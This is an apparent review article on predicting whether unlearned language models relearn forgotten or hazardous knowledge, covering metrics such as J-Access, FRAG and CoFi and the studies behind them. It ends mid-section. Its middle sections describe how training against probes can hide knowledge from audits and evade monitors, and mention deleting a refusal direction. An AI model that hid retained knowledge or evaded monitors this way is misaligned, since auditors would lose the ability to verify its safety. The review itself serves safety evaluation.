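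Because the test is multiple-choice, even a model that knows nothing has a recovery rate above zero. Suppose the original model gets 70 percent of four-option questions right. A model that guesses gets 25 percent right, which is a recovery rate of 36 percent. A recovery rate of 88 percent means 61.6 percent correct, or 81 percent of the way from guessing to the original score.

Multiple-choice accuracy can also overstate recovery. Scoring usually compares the probabilities of the answer options, so a model can pick the right letter and then write an explanation that supports another option, or an incoherent one. A stricter test has the model write out its answer and reasons, then checks whether they are correct as often as the original model's.

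Most forecasting studies may underestimate recovery because they use facts about the invented authors in TOFU, which models learn through fine-tuning. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, facts from pretraining seemed to return more readily than random birthdays learned through fine-tuning. Real hazardous knowledge may therefore be easier to restore than the TOFU results suggest.

Some models don't recover. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) put a 6-billion-parameter Yi model through 100 unlearning requests in a row, then retrained it on the forgotten texts. Before retraining, they measured how far its hidden states had moved by projecting each layer's average hidden state onto the original model's two main directions of variation and averaging the shifts in these points across all layers. The original model was 78.9 percent accurate on the forgotten texts.

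| Learning rate in unlearning | Accuracy after unlearning | Shift in hidden states | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 133.2 | 2.1% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that a large shift predicts poor recovery. It does in this case, but the learning rate and the accuracy right after unlearning also predict it. The model with the large shift had also collapsed. Its accuracy on texts it was supposed to retain fell from 65.5 percent to zero, and retraining raised it only to 1.8 percent.

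Xu and colleagues also tested a method that changes only the most influential weights. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the forgotten texts to 27.8 percent but left accuracy on retained texts at 51.4 percent. Retraining on unrelated data raised accuracy on the forgotten texts only to 31.5 percent. Xu and colleagues call this "seemingly irreversible", but the retraining data contained none of the forgotten texts. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

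### Reading a name that the model doesn't say

The most thorough forecasting test so far uses J-Access, a score that Song and colleagues designed for unlearned models. If a question describes one of TOFU's invented authors without giving the name, and the unlearned model doesn't produce it, J-Access measures whether the name is still readable in the model's middle and later layers.

The reading comes from the Jacobian lens. Unlike the logit lens, it first estimates what the remaining layers would do to a hidden state. Let $h_{\ell,p}$ be the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and token position $p$, and let $T$ be a later target layer. The lens uses the matrix

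$$J_\ell = \text{average of }\ \frac{\partial h_{T,q}}{\partial h_{\ell,p}} \quad (q \ge p).$$

Each entry of $J_\ell$ is the average effect of a small change in one entry of the earlier hidden state on one entry of the later one. The average runs over ordinary text and over all pairs of positions in which $q$ is the same as $p$ or comes after it. The lens then gives every token a score:

$$z_{\ell,p} = W_U\,\text{Norm}\big(J_\ell\,h_{\ell,p}\big),$$

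where Norm is the rescaling that the model itself applies just before its output matrix $W_U$. Since $J_\ell$ is an average, the lens treats the later layers as if they did the same thing to every input. It could therefore miss a name that the model retrieves through a route it rarely uses in ordinary text.

A question counts as accessible if any piece of the author's name is among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any of the chosen layers and positions. With so many places to look, some pieces of names will appear by accident. Song and colleagues correct for this with the original model, which learned the authors, and a retain-only model, which never did. If $A$ is the share of accessible questions, then

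$$\text{J-Access} = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{retain-only}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{retain-only}}}.$$

For illustration, suppose that the name is accessible for 55 percent of questions in the unlearned model, 20 percent in the retain-only model and 70 percent in the original. The score is

$$\frac{0.55-0.20}{0.70-0.20} = 0.70,$$

so unlearning has closed 30 percent of the gap between the original model and one that never learned the names.

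All three percentages cover only the questions that the unlearned model fails to answer. This keeps J-Access separate from ordinary leaks, but different models are then scored on different questions. If a model still answers half the questions, its score comes entirely from the other half, which are probably the ones it knew less well before unlearning.

The score is also limited to settings where a retain-only model is available. TOFU supplies one, but for knowledge learned in pretraining, a developer would have to pretrain the model again without that knowledge.

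Song and colleagues applied J-Access to 398 public TOFU models that other researchers had produced with eight unlearning methods. In 85 percent of them, forgotten names were more accessible than in the retain-only model. The difference was statistically significant in 73 percent after correction for multiple testing. The median score was 0.69. Checks with authors the models had never seen and decoy names suggest that the lens was detecting the forgotten authors specifically. Refitting the lens after unlearning made little difference.

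Median J-Access by method ranged from 0.00 for NPO to 1.00 for fine-tuning on "I don't know" answers. RMU had a median of 0.88, although Goel and colleagues had estimated that it left the least knowledge of the five methods they tested. The J-Access result agrees better with the decoders and relearning tests that found plenty of knowledge in RMU models. Models produced by the same method also varied widely, so one model is weak evidence about a method in general.

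### What the score predicted

For the forecasting test, Song and colleagues retrained a selection of these models on questions about some of the forgotten authors, then asked about the others. A fact counts as revived if the model's answer overlapped with the correct one less than half as much as the original model's answer did before retraining, and at least half as much afterward. Excess revival is the share of facts revived minus the share revived in a retain-only model after the same retraining. For example, if 40 percent of facts return in an unlearned model and 5 percent in the retain-only model, excess revival is 35 percentage points.

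The researchers also counted the training steps a model needed before its average probability for the correct answers reached half the original level.

Correlations are hard to interpret on their own, so the table below also estimates how often the higher-scoring of two models would turn out to be the easier one to restore. If scores and outcomes roughly follow a bell curve, that probability is about

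$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi \arcsin\!\left(2\sin\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\right)$$

for a Spearman correlation of $\rho$ in the expected direction. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Models compared | Outcome | Correlation with J-Access | Pairs ranked correctly (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All retrained models | Excess revival | +0.35 | 62% |
| Models from the same method | Excess revival | +0.45 | 65% |
| Same method, score also counts words from the answers | Excess revival | +0.71 | 76% |
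| All retrained models | Steps to recover | −0.70 | 75% |
| Models that passed the forgetting test | Excess revival | +0.18 | 56% |

The comparison within methods is especially useful because differences between unlearning methods can't explain its result. Adjusting for the standard forgetting and utility scores lowered the overall correlation only slightly, from +0.35 to +0.33.

The increase from +0.45 to +0.71 makes sense because the broader score covers the content of the answers as well as the author's name, and the retraining test measures the answers. But this was a secondary version of the score, so the result needs replication with this version as the main prediction.

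The correlation between J-Access and recovery steps may simply reflect weak unlearning, which can leave names more accessible and also leave the correct answers with a fairly high probability, so that the model starts closer to recovery. To find out whether J-Access adds predictive information beyond each model's average answer probability before retraining, researchers would need to compare the two.

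The correlation of +0.18 matters most to an auditor. A developer can reject models that fail the forgetting test without looking inside them, so the auditor needs to find the fragile ones among those that pass. In that group, using J-Access to choose the safer of two models would be right only slightly more often than chance. Even with 100 models, the 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.18 would run from about −0.02 to 0.36.

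Part of the drop may be statistical, because models that pass the same test tend to resemble one another, and correlations usually shrink when scores and outcomes vary less. J-Access does much better at the extremes. Gradient difference models with shallow unlearning scored 0.62 and recovered 80 percent of the facts, while those with deep unlearning scored 0.09 and recovered 2.5 percent. However, Song and colleagues chose these models because their Unlearning Depth Scores were very different, and auditors would typically have to distinguish between more similar models.

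### Why individual facts are harder to predict

J-Access was almost useless for predicting which facts would return. Song and colleagues scored each fact by how highly the lens ranked its words, then calculated how well the scores separated facts that revived from facts that stayed suppressed:

| Score before retraining | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.582 |
| Best of six tests for whether a text was in the training data | 0.579 |
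| J-Access, including answer words | 0.555 |
| Logit lens | 0.548 |
| J-Access, with the direction of the prediction fixed in advance | 0.504 |

Even the best of these scores is a weak predictor of relearning. Adding J-Access to a model that already used the output-based scores raised its AUROC by 0.0002.

This would make sense if, as Song and colleagues suggest, unlearning blocks a retrieval route shared by many facts. Small differences in how readable the facts were beforehand would then matter little, and J-Access would measure how badly the route is blocked, which is a property of the whole model.

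One way to test this is to retrain many copies of the same unlearned model, varying the authors in the retraining data and the order of the examples. If the same facts return every time, something in the model must distinguish them beforehand, and J-Access does not capture it. If different facts return each time, the outcome depends mostly on the retraining, so no measurement of the model beforehand could predict it well.

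Much of what the facts share may be the wording of their questions and answers. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model forget ten TOFU authors, then tried to restore the authors' full names by retraining it on either of two sets of questions. One set asked for other details about the same authors, such as a birthplace. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the forgotten questions.

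The similarly worded questions worked much better than the questions about the right authors with all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, the similarly worded questions restored forgotten names within a few updates. The questions about the right authors restored none, even though some of them contained the forgotten names, as in "In which city and country was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born?"

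To measure similarity in wording, Yoon and colleagues counted the smallest number of single-character edits, $d$, that turns one text into the other:

$$\text{similarity}(s_1,s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}.$$

Their successful questions had an average similarity of 0.45 to the forgotten ones, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the same authors. The successful questions also produced more similar hidden states in the unlearned model and pushed its weights in a more similar direction.

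The researchers then examined the parts of each answer separately. Many answers begin with a phrase like "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. Unlearning made the repeated phrase improbable faster than it did the names. Retraining on similarly worded questions restores the phrase, and the name can then follow. A whole group of facts would share a route in this case, because they would all depend on the same few opening words. Song and colleagues retrained their models on other questions from the same benchmark, so they may have restored such phrases too.

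However, the two sets of retraining questions differ in more than wording. The successful ones also ask for the same kind of fact, so the model might be recovering the general skill of recalling an author's name. In a second experiment, Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning. The names then no longer returned after 50 unlearning steps, even though the questions still asked for names. Wording therefore seems to matter, though the type of question may matter too.

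When Yoon and colleagues trained on every dataset for the same number of steps and took the best result along the way, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, "Lorem ipsum" filler text brought the knowledge back about as well as text about Harry Potter. Earlier evidence that shared topic was the main cause of relearning came from a benchmark that trained models once through each dataset, so larger datasets also meant more training.

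### The same models, ranked differently

Changing the retraining data can reverse which of two models looks safer. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) retrained 1-billion-parameter Llama models on different mixtures of forgotten and retained questions from TOFU. The outcome they measured was extraction strength, the largest share of an answer that the model can complete word for word after seeing the beginning. If the model needs the first 40 percent of an answer to complete the rest correctly, extraction strength is 0.6.

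| Retraining data (one pass) | RMU | NPO | Retain-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.060 |
| Retained questions | 0.039 | 0.097 | 0.059 |
| Forgotten questions | 0.038 | 0.093 | 0.066 |
| Both | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.068 |

RMU looks slightly safer than NPO after retraining on either set alone, but much worse after retraining on both. The retain-only model barely changes, so the jump to 0.461 isn't new learning. Retraining on the forgotten questions alone may restore so little because one pass through them is a much shorter run. Run length can't explain the difference between retraining on the retained questions and on the full mixture, because those two runs are nearly the same length.

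More training narrows the differences again. After ten passes through the full mixture, extraction strength was 0.999 for RMU and 0.820 for NPO. The retain-only model had reached 0.365 by then, so some of the apparent recovery was new learning.

A single score per model cannot rank RMU and NPO correctly under all these conditions. A forecast would have to account for the retraining data, and Yoon and colleagues' comparison of training directions suggests how. Before retraining, a developer could calculate the weight changes that the proposed data and the forgotten data would each produce, then measure how similar they are. This is practical for a company that reviews customers' fine-tuning data, but not for one that has released its weights publicly.

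### Reading the change in the weights

Chen and colleagues also proposed the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), a predictor that measures whether unlearning changed the weights that matter most for the forgotten text, rather than trying to read the forgotten content.

In a linear layer, the weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies input channel $j$ and adds the result to output $i$. Let $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ be the typical size of channel $j$ on forgotten and retained text in the original model. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the importance of the weight for each kind of text is

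$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f}.$$

If $D_{ij}$ is the square of the change that unlearning made to the weight, then

$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F,D) - \cos(R,D),$$

where the cosines treat all the entries as one long list. A high value means that the changes are concentrated on weights that matter more for the forgotten text.

For example, suppose two weights both have size 1. The first weight's channel is three times as active on forgotten text as on retained text, and the second's is equally active on both, so $F = (3, 1)$ and $R = (1/3, 1)$. If unlearning changes only the first weight, $D = (1, 0)$ and FRAG is $0.95 - 0.32 = 0.63$. If it changes both weights equally, $D = (1, 1)$, its cosines with $F$ and $R$ are both 0.89, and FRAG is zero.

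The reason this might predict recovery comes from how training changes a weight. If the layer's output is $y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}x_j$, the gradient of the loss $L$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\,x_j.$$

When channel $j$ is inactive on the retraining text, $x_j$ is zero and the weight receives no gradient, so retraining does not undo the change that unlearning made to it.

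Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this protection weakens if the retraining data includes forgotten text, which activates those channels again. Their choice of optimizer, AdamW, may weaken it too, because it rescales each weight's gradient. A small but steady gradient can then move a weight almost as far as a large one, so only channels that stay almost completely inactive are well protected.

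FRAG still did well in the harder test, where the retraining data contained both forgotten and retained questions. Across 30 models, its Spearman correlation with the increase in extraction strength was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for the total distance the weights had moved. FRAG's correlation should be negative, because a higher FRAG should mean less recovery. Six of the models came from an unlearning method that Chen and colleagues designed on the same principle as FRAG. Without those six, the correlations were −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance.

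The 30 models provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only five methods, each applied to two base models and three forget sets. Two of the methods set selected weights to zero, and the other three adjust weights throughout the network. The 18 models from these three methods scored between −0.002 and 0.016 percent, while every model from the zeroing methods scored at least 0.2 percent. Among the 18, extraction strength rose by 0.07 to 0.78, with no consistent relation to the rounded scores in the paper.

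Someone who knew only which methods set weights to zero could therefore have made a similar forecast. Chen and colleagues say that FRAG separates those methods from ordinary unlearning methods much better than it ranks the ordinary ones against one another. J-Access's correlation, by contrast, remained among models produced by the same method.

FRAG is at least fast, taking about 25 seconds for a 1-billion-parameter model, while the shortest retraining test takes about 30 minutes. But half an hour is a short wait before releasing a model, and retraining a copy measures recovery directly. The time saved matters more to a developer comparing hundreds of settings or testing many kinds of retraining.

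### Models that only look robust

A model can look robust to relearning because it never forgot anything. Chen and colleagues showed this by adding random noise to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The noise moved the weights almost as far as real unlearning did, and accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions then fell slightly during retraining, so the noisy model looks robust by either measure. But its accuracy before retraining was 56.2 percent, compared with 58.3 percent for the original, so there was almost nothing to restore. The noisy model scored 0.39 percent on FRAG, while the model produced by Chen and colleagues' own method scored 9.20 percent.

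This complicates the results of Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*. One of their measures, Concept Fisher or CoFi, tracks how unlearning changes the sensitivity of a model's error to each weight. For a set of texts $C$, the sensitivity to weight $i$ is

$$\hat F_i(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2.$$

The CoFi shift is the size of the change in this list of sensitivities, as a percentage of the original list's size. Ataee and Triantafillou calculated it on hazardous text for 11 unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then retrained them. Versions with a larger shift tended to recover more (Spearman correlation of 0.65).

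At first, this seems to contradict Xu and colleagues, who found that a large shift in hidden states meant less recovery. The difference lies partly in which models each study included. Ataee and Triantafillou's models fall into three groups:

| Group | CoFi shift on hazardous text | Accuracy regained in retraining (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Three that had barely changed | At most 0.08% | −0.2 to 0.6 |
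| Five that had changed without collapsing | 6.1% to 7.6% | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Three that had collapsed | 2.8% to 14.2% | 0.0 to 1.2 |

Models that had barely changed had little to regain, and the collapsed models couldn't regain what they had lost. Much of the correlation therefore comes from the difference between models that forgot something and models that didn't. Leaving out the collapsed models raises the correlation only to 0.68, and three of the remaining eight had hardly forgotten anything.

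A model can't regain much more accuracy than it lost, so accuracy before and after unlearning is an obvious alternative predictor. DPO had the largest CoFi shift of the five models in the middle group, but it had lost only 9 percent of its original accuracy on hazardous questions. RMU had lost 48 percent and a variant of it 54 percent, and they regained 27 and 30 percentage points. The correlation of 0.65 is also uncertain because it comes from just 11 models, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Ataee and Triantafillou don't present a large shift as proof of lasting removal, and their results suggest that it may be closer to a sign that the removal won't last.

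CoFi is more useful for detecting collapse. The three collapsed models also had shifts of 11 to 15 percent on ordinary encyclopedia text, while the five in the middle group had shifts of about 2 percent or less. Researchers can run this check before retraining, although a simple test of general ability would probably identify the same models.

Collapse can also make a model look fragile. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) studied image classifiers that had unlearned one class of image, such as one kind of animal. They compared each classifier's hidden states with those of classifiers trained from scratch without that class, on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. They then retrained each classifier on five images from the missing class until it recognized at least 90 percent of new images from that class.

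| Classifier | Similarity on the forgotten class | Runs that recovered | Passes needed | Accuracy on other classes at recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the class | 0.80 | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 0.60 | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 0.63 | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0.09 | 0 of 3 | – | – |

After unlearning with SSD or POUR-D, classifiers regained the class faster than classifiers that had never seen it, and kept more of their other abilities. This is good evidence that the two methods had suppressed the class without erasing it. But a classifier's similarity to one trained from scratch didn't predict how quickly it would regain the class. The POUR-D classifier was slightly more similar than the SSD classifier and recovered sooner, while the Amnesiac classifier was by far the least similar and never recovered.

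The SCRUB model seems to have recovered the forgotten class fastest, but at that point it got every image from the other classes wrong, presumably because it had started to assign nearly every image to the forgotten class. A forecast that counted this as rapid recovery would be predicting damage to the classifier, so a relearning test has to measure retained abilities at the same time as the forgotten one.

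## What happens when a model is trained to lower the reading

J-Access, the score for how readable forgotten names still are, moderately predicted recovery in models whose developers hadn't tried to lower the score. Since higher scores tend to mean more recovery, the obvious next step is to penalize high scores during training. This helps only if the penalty removes the knowledge, but it could instead leave the knowledge in place and make it harder to read in an audit.

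### A penalty on J-Access

Song and colleagues trained models to lower the reading by adding a penalty on readable names to the unlearning objective, at weights of 0, 5 and 10, with three random seeds each. They then retrained the models and counted the facts that came back. For comparison, they did the same with models unlearned without the penalty, including some with high and some with low Unlearning Depth Scores. This score is measured by activation patching, and 1 means complete erasure.

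| Models | J-Access | Depth score | Utility | Facts revived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 28.3% |
| Penalty weight 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 34.7% |
| Penalty weight 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 38.7% |
| Gradient difference, deep | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 2.5% |
| RMU, deep | 0.05 | 0.99 | – | 0.0% |
| Gradient difference, shallow | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 80.0% |
| RMU, shallow | 0.59 | 0.17 | – | 69.5% |
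| DPO toward "I don't know" | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 2.0% |

The penalty lowered J-Access by 0.12, but more facts came back, with revival rising by 10 percentage points. A straight line through the two gradient difference rows would have predicted that revival would fall by about 18 points. The depth score hardly changed, which suggests that the hidden states still contained about as much usable information as before. Song and colleagues conclude that the penalty hid the knowledge from the audit without deleting it.

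The evidence that revival didn't fall is stronger than the evidence that it rose. With three runs per setting, even if every run at weight 10 had revived more facts than every run at weight 0, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. The penalty also reduced the models' general usefulness, which may have affected relearning.

The depth score doesn't fully explain how many facts return either. The models trained toward "I don't know" had a depth score of 0.81, only slightly above that of the penalized models, but just 2 percent of their facts returned. Song and colleagues didn't train any model to raise its depth score, so it isn't known whether that score would be more reliable than the probe reading as a training target.

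### How the score can fall while the knowledge stays

The Jacobian lens is easy to satisfy. If we leave out its rescaling step, the score it gives to token $t$ at layer $\ell$ is

$$(J_\ell^\top u_t)\cdot h_\ell,$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state, $J_\ell$ is the lens's matrix and $u_t$ is the row of the output matrix for that token. The score for each piece of a name therefore depends on the hidden state's position along a single direction. Training can push the hidden state back along a few such directions and leave the rest of the vector alone. It doesn't have to push far, because a name stops counting as accessible once none of its pieces is among the ten highest-scoring tokens. The later layers respond to the whole hidden state, so further training can still make use of what remains.

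Without the penalty, a model can end up with a low score because it lost the knowledge, among other reasons. The penalty adds an easier way to lower the score, so a low score is weaker evidence that the knowledge was deleted. More generally, training can shape a model's activations to evade a monitor without changing the behavior the monitor is supposed to detect.

### Training against a memorization probe

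Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained models against a linear probe instead. Their probe detects whether a model has memorized a text, whatever the text says. In the main experiments on Pythia-70M, a small language model, they used seven texts the model could largely recite, such as software licenses, and paired each with a similar text it hadn't memorized. They trained the probe on six pairs, tested it on the seventh, and repeated this for every pair. At the last layer, the probe was right 92.9 percent of the time.

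The model relied little on the probe's direction to recite the texts. When Rupa and Andy deleted that direction from the hidden states at layer 4, the signature disappeared there but partly returned by layer 6. The average probability the model assigned to each token of the memorized texts fell by at most 11 percent.

Probe-geometry alignment fine-tunes the model so that memorized texts and their controls have similar values along the probe's direction at each layer. It refits the probe every 25 steps and leaves the other directions unconstrained. The log-probability of the memorized texts fell by 3.25 nats, making them about 26 times less likely, and the model became modestly worse at predicting other text. A fresh probe at the last layer then misclassified every held-out text.

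The title of the May 2026 version describes this as erasing the signature "below chance". But a probe that is always wrong is still fully informative, because reversing its answers makes them all correct. In their revised analysis, Rupa and Andy therefore report the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy, which is 100 percent here. They conclude that alignment reversed the signature rather than removing it.

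Another possible explanation is that the probe was tested on one pair at a time. Suppose alignment has made the two groups equal on average, and the memorized-minus-control differences for three pairs are +2, −1 and −1. If we leave out the first pair, the other two suggest that memorized texts score lower, which is wrong for the first. If we leave out either of the others, the remaining pairs average +0.5 and suggest that memorized texts score higher, which is wrong for the pair left out. The probe fails every time even though the three pairs have no consistent signature, and reversing its answers wouldn't help with a new text. Testing the probe on memorized texts that weren't used in the alignment would show which explanation is right.

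A different probe gives clearer evidence that the alignment was incomplete. The method had targeted only the hidden state at the last token. When Rupa and Andy averaged the hidden states over all tokens, a newly trained linear probe still scored 91 to 96 percent at layers 3 to 5. After they aligned these averages too, the linear probe dropped to about 55 percent at those layers. But the best nonlinear probe still scored 79 percent at layer 3, and the reading at the last layer was back at 93 percent. Each round of training mostly affected the kind of reading it targeted.

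### Secrets that return in a few steps

Rupa and Andy also ran a relearning test on a toy transformer with about 810,000 parameters, which had not gone through probe-geometry alignment. The model had learned to recite a secret, and they edited selected weights to stop it. They then trained it on the secret until it gave the secret a probability above 0.9.

| Weights edited | Steps until the secret returned |
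|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Value matrix in the attention layers | 1 |
| Feedforward block | 3 |
| Both of these | 3 |
| Token embeddings | 2 |

The edits gave little protection. But the test lacked a comparison model that had never learned the secret, and a network this small might memorize one short string in a few steps anyway.

Training on the secret itself undid the edits, but training on background text that didn't contain the secret did not. After 50 steps on the background text, the edited model still gave the secret a probability below 0.003. Neither result shows how quickly an aligned model would relearn a suppressed behavior.

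### Updating the probe as the model changes

Training against a probe can change behavior if the probe keeps up with the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compared frozen probes with probes that the researchers updated after every training step. One of the models was a version of Llama 3 without its refusal behavior. For each token, the training penalty was

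$$\max(0,\;1+z(h)),$$

where $z(h)$ is the probe's harmfulness score for the hidden state, so the penalty disappears once the score is −1 or lower. A second term kept the model close to its original behavior on ordinary requests.

With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero, but the models' answers still scored above 0.40 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. The hidden states had only moved across the probes' fixed boundary. Updating the probes made the answers much less harmful and, in a separate experiment on a Qwen model, raised an honesty score from 0.47 to as much as 0.75.

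The harmless answers were often strange. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, treating "bomb" as slang for very tasty. Others produced garbled text, and at most 1 percent of answers were explicit refusals. In one recovery test, the researchers deleted the refusal direction, which raised the harmfulness of the ordinary Llama chat model from 0.09 to 0.76 but changed that of the probe-trained models by no more than 0.07. The probe-trained models almost never refused, so they had little refusal behavior to delete, and this result is weak evidence that other attacks would fail too.

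Probes trained from scratch after fine-tuning still detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 or 0.89 before. This is promising for monitoring individual answers, but it doesn't help with forecasting, because the reading is almost the same for a model that answers harmful requests and for one that mostly doesn't.

Updating isn't a complete solution either. Rupa and Andy refitted their probe throughout training, and the signature was still readable from averages over tokens.

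### Starting again from new weights

A more direct way to prevent recovery is to train a model that doesn't inherit the old weights. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the next-token probabilities of another, the teacher. A student with random initial weights starts with no suppressed knowledge and can learn only what the teacher's outputs reveal.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested how much the starting weights matter. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and a teacher model on English alone. They then distilled the teacher into two students, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students matched the teacher's outputs almost perfectly on English and Korean text.

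The researchers then trained the teacher and both students on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, at ten learning rates. The student with the bilingual model's weights relearned Korean much faster than the others at every rate. The student with random weights learned it about as slowly as the teacher, which had never seen Korean. The results were similar for 300-million-parameter models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

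The two students' outputs were nearly identical, so output-based tests could hardly have predicted the difference, but a probe might have. Rupa and Andy ran a similar distillation on their toy model, starting the student from the weights of a model that had memorized nine secrets. Afterward, the student's outputs were almost indistinguishable from those of a teacher that had memorized nothing, but the memorization probe scored 92 percent on the student and at most 66 percent on the teacher. Researchers would need to probe and retrain the same students to find out whether this gap predicts relearning. They would also need to show that the probe adds information beyond the training log, which already records which student started from the old weights.

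In practice, developers don't have a teacher that never learned the unwanted material. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore used ordinary unlearned models as teachers and distilled them into students with random weights. These students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model retrained from scratch on filtered data. But distillation can also pass on unwanted knowledge that a teacher still has and damage to its other abilities. The weakest result was for RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher still solved 6.8 percent of the problems it was meant to forget and only 62 percent of those it was meant to retain, compared with 1.3 and 80 percent for the best method.

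It is also expensive. In the language experiment, unlearning took 100 steps for two of the three methods, while the student needed as many steps as the original pretraining. To lower the cost, the researchers damaged the unlearned model's weights without fully replacing them:

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $\theta$ is the unlearned model's weights and $N$ is random noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, each weight shrinks to 40 percent of its old value and gains a little noise. Distillation then repairs the damaged model until it recovers at least 95 percent of its teacher's performance on the retained material, or until it has gone once through the pretraining data.

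Models that were damaged more relearned more slowly but took more compute to repair. At the strongest setting, they resisted relearning as well as models retrained on filtered data, and used 60 to 80 percent as much compute. The method needs labels for about 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, while filtering requires a developer to check all of it.

Results were weaker on Gemma 2 2B, a pretrained model that was trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Relearning slowed, but scores on a general-knowledge test fell by 4.88 percent on average, and some methods that need less compute offered a similar tradeoff. The researchers suspect they repaired this model too little, since their data amounted to only 0.015 percent of its pretraining corpus.

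### Keeping one measure out of training

A developer who trains against an internal score should keep at least one other measure out of training. They also shouldn't use that second measure to choose which version of the model to release, because picking the best of several hundred versions also favors those whose scores happen to be misleadingly good.

The reserved measure needs to be different enough from the one in training. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, held back two probes that they had trained on different examples of the same property. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on toxic comments, with and without a penalty from other toxicity probes:

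| Probes tested after fine-tuning | AUROC without penalty | AUROC with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Used in the penalty | 0.974 | 0.942–0.958 |
| Held back | 0.957 | 0.943–0.947 |
| Retrained afterward | 0.958 | 0.957–0.973 |

The held-back probes lost some accuracy too, while the retrained ones lost almost none. These differences are small and come from a single seed, but they suggest that a second probe of the same kind is a weak safeguard unless someone retrains it on the finished model.

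A probe can also become less accurate when no one trains against it. Wehner and Fritz ran DPO with preferences from a text classifier and used no probes in training. Afterward, the held-back probes had an AUROC of only 0.866, compared with 0.938 when a probe chose the preferred answers. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that training has taught a model to evade its monitors.

For unlearning, the best measure to keep out of training is a relearning test, because it measures the outcome the score is supposed to predict. If the developer already uses relearning during training, the final test should use different data and run longer, since RMU models that looked safe after one kind of retraining recovered far more of the unlearned knowledge after another.

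The direct evidence that optimizing a score can make it unreliable for predicting relearning comes from nine training runs by Song and colleagues, which used one score and one benchmark about fictional authors. The other experiments, mostly on models far smaller than those in commercial use, show that training can change a reading without a matching change in behavior, or that output tests can miss what a model will relearn. These results don't establish that every internal score will fail as a training target.

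## Tracking refusal while a model is fine-tuned on harmless data

When fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a chat model's refusals, the suppressed behavior that returns is compliance with harmful requests. The probes in this research test whether the model recognizes a request as harmful. Because they don't measure the harmful answer itself, they could at best predict whether the model will keep refusing.

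A fine-tuned model that refuses less often may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them as well as before and comply anyway. Refusal rates look the same in both cases, and Cao and colleagues designed their study to tell the two cases apart.

### 138 fine-tuned models

They fine-tuned eight chat models from five families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca contain instructions and answers, GSM8K contains math word problems, and MedQA contains medical exam questions. They trained each model on each dataset three times for 200 steps with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. This produced 120 fine-tuned models. They also trained all the weights of two of the eight chat models on the three instruction datasets, which produced another 18.

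Each model then responded to 288 harmful requests, and another language model judged whether each response complied. Cao and colleagues counted refusal as weakened if compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 models.

The type of data affected refusal most. Instruction data weakened it in 63 of 72 LoRA runs, while math problems and exam questions did so in only 3 of 48, all OLMo-2 models trained on math. Training all the weights weakened refusal more than LoRA did, and the resulting models complied with 41 to 84 percent of harmful requests. Runs that differed only in their random seed could end up as much as 26 points apart.

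### Two readings, a few tokens apart

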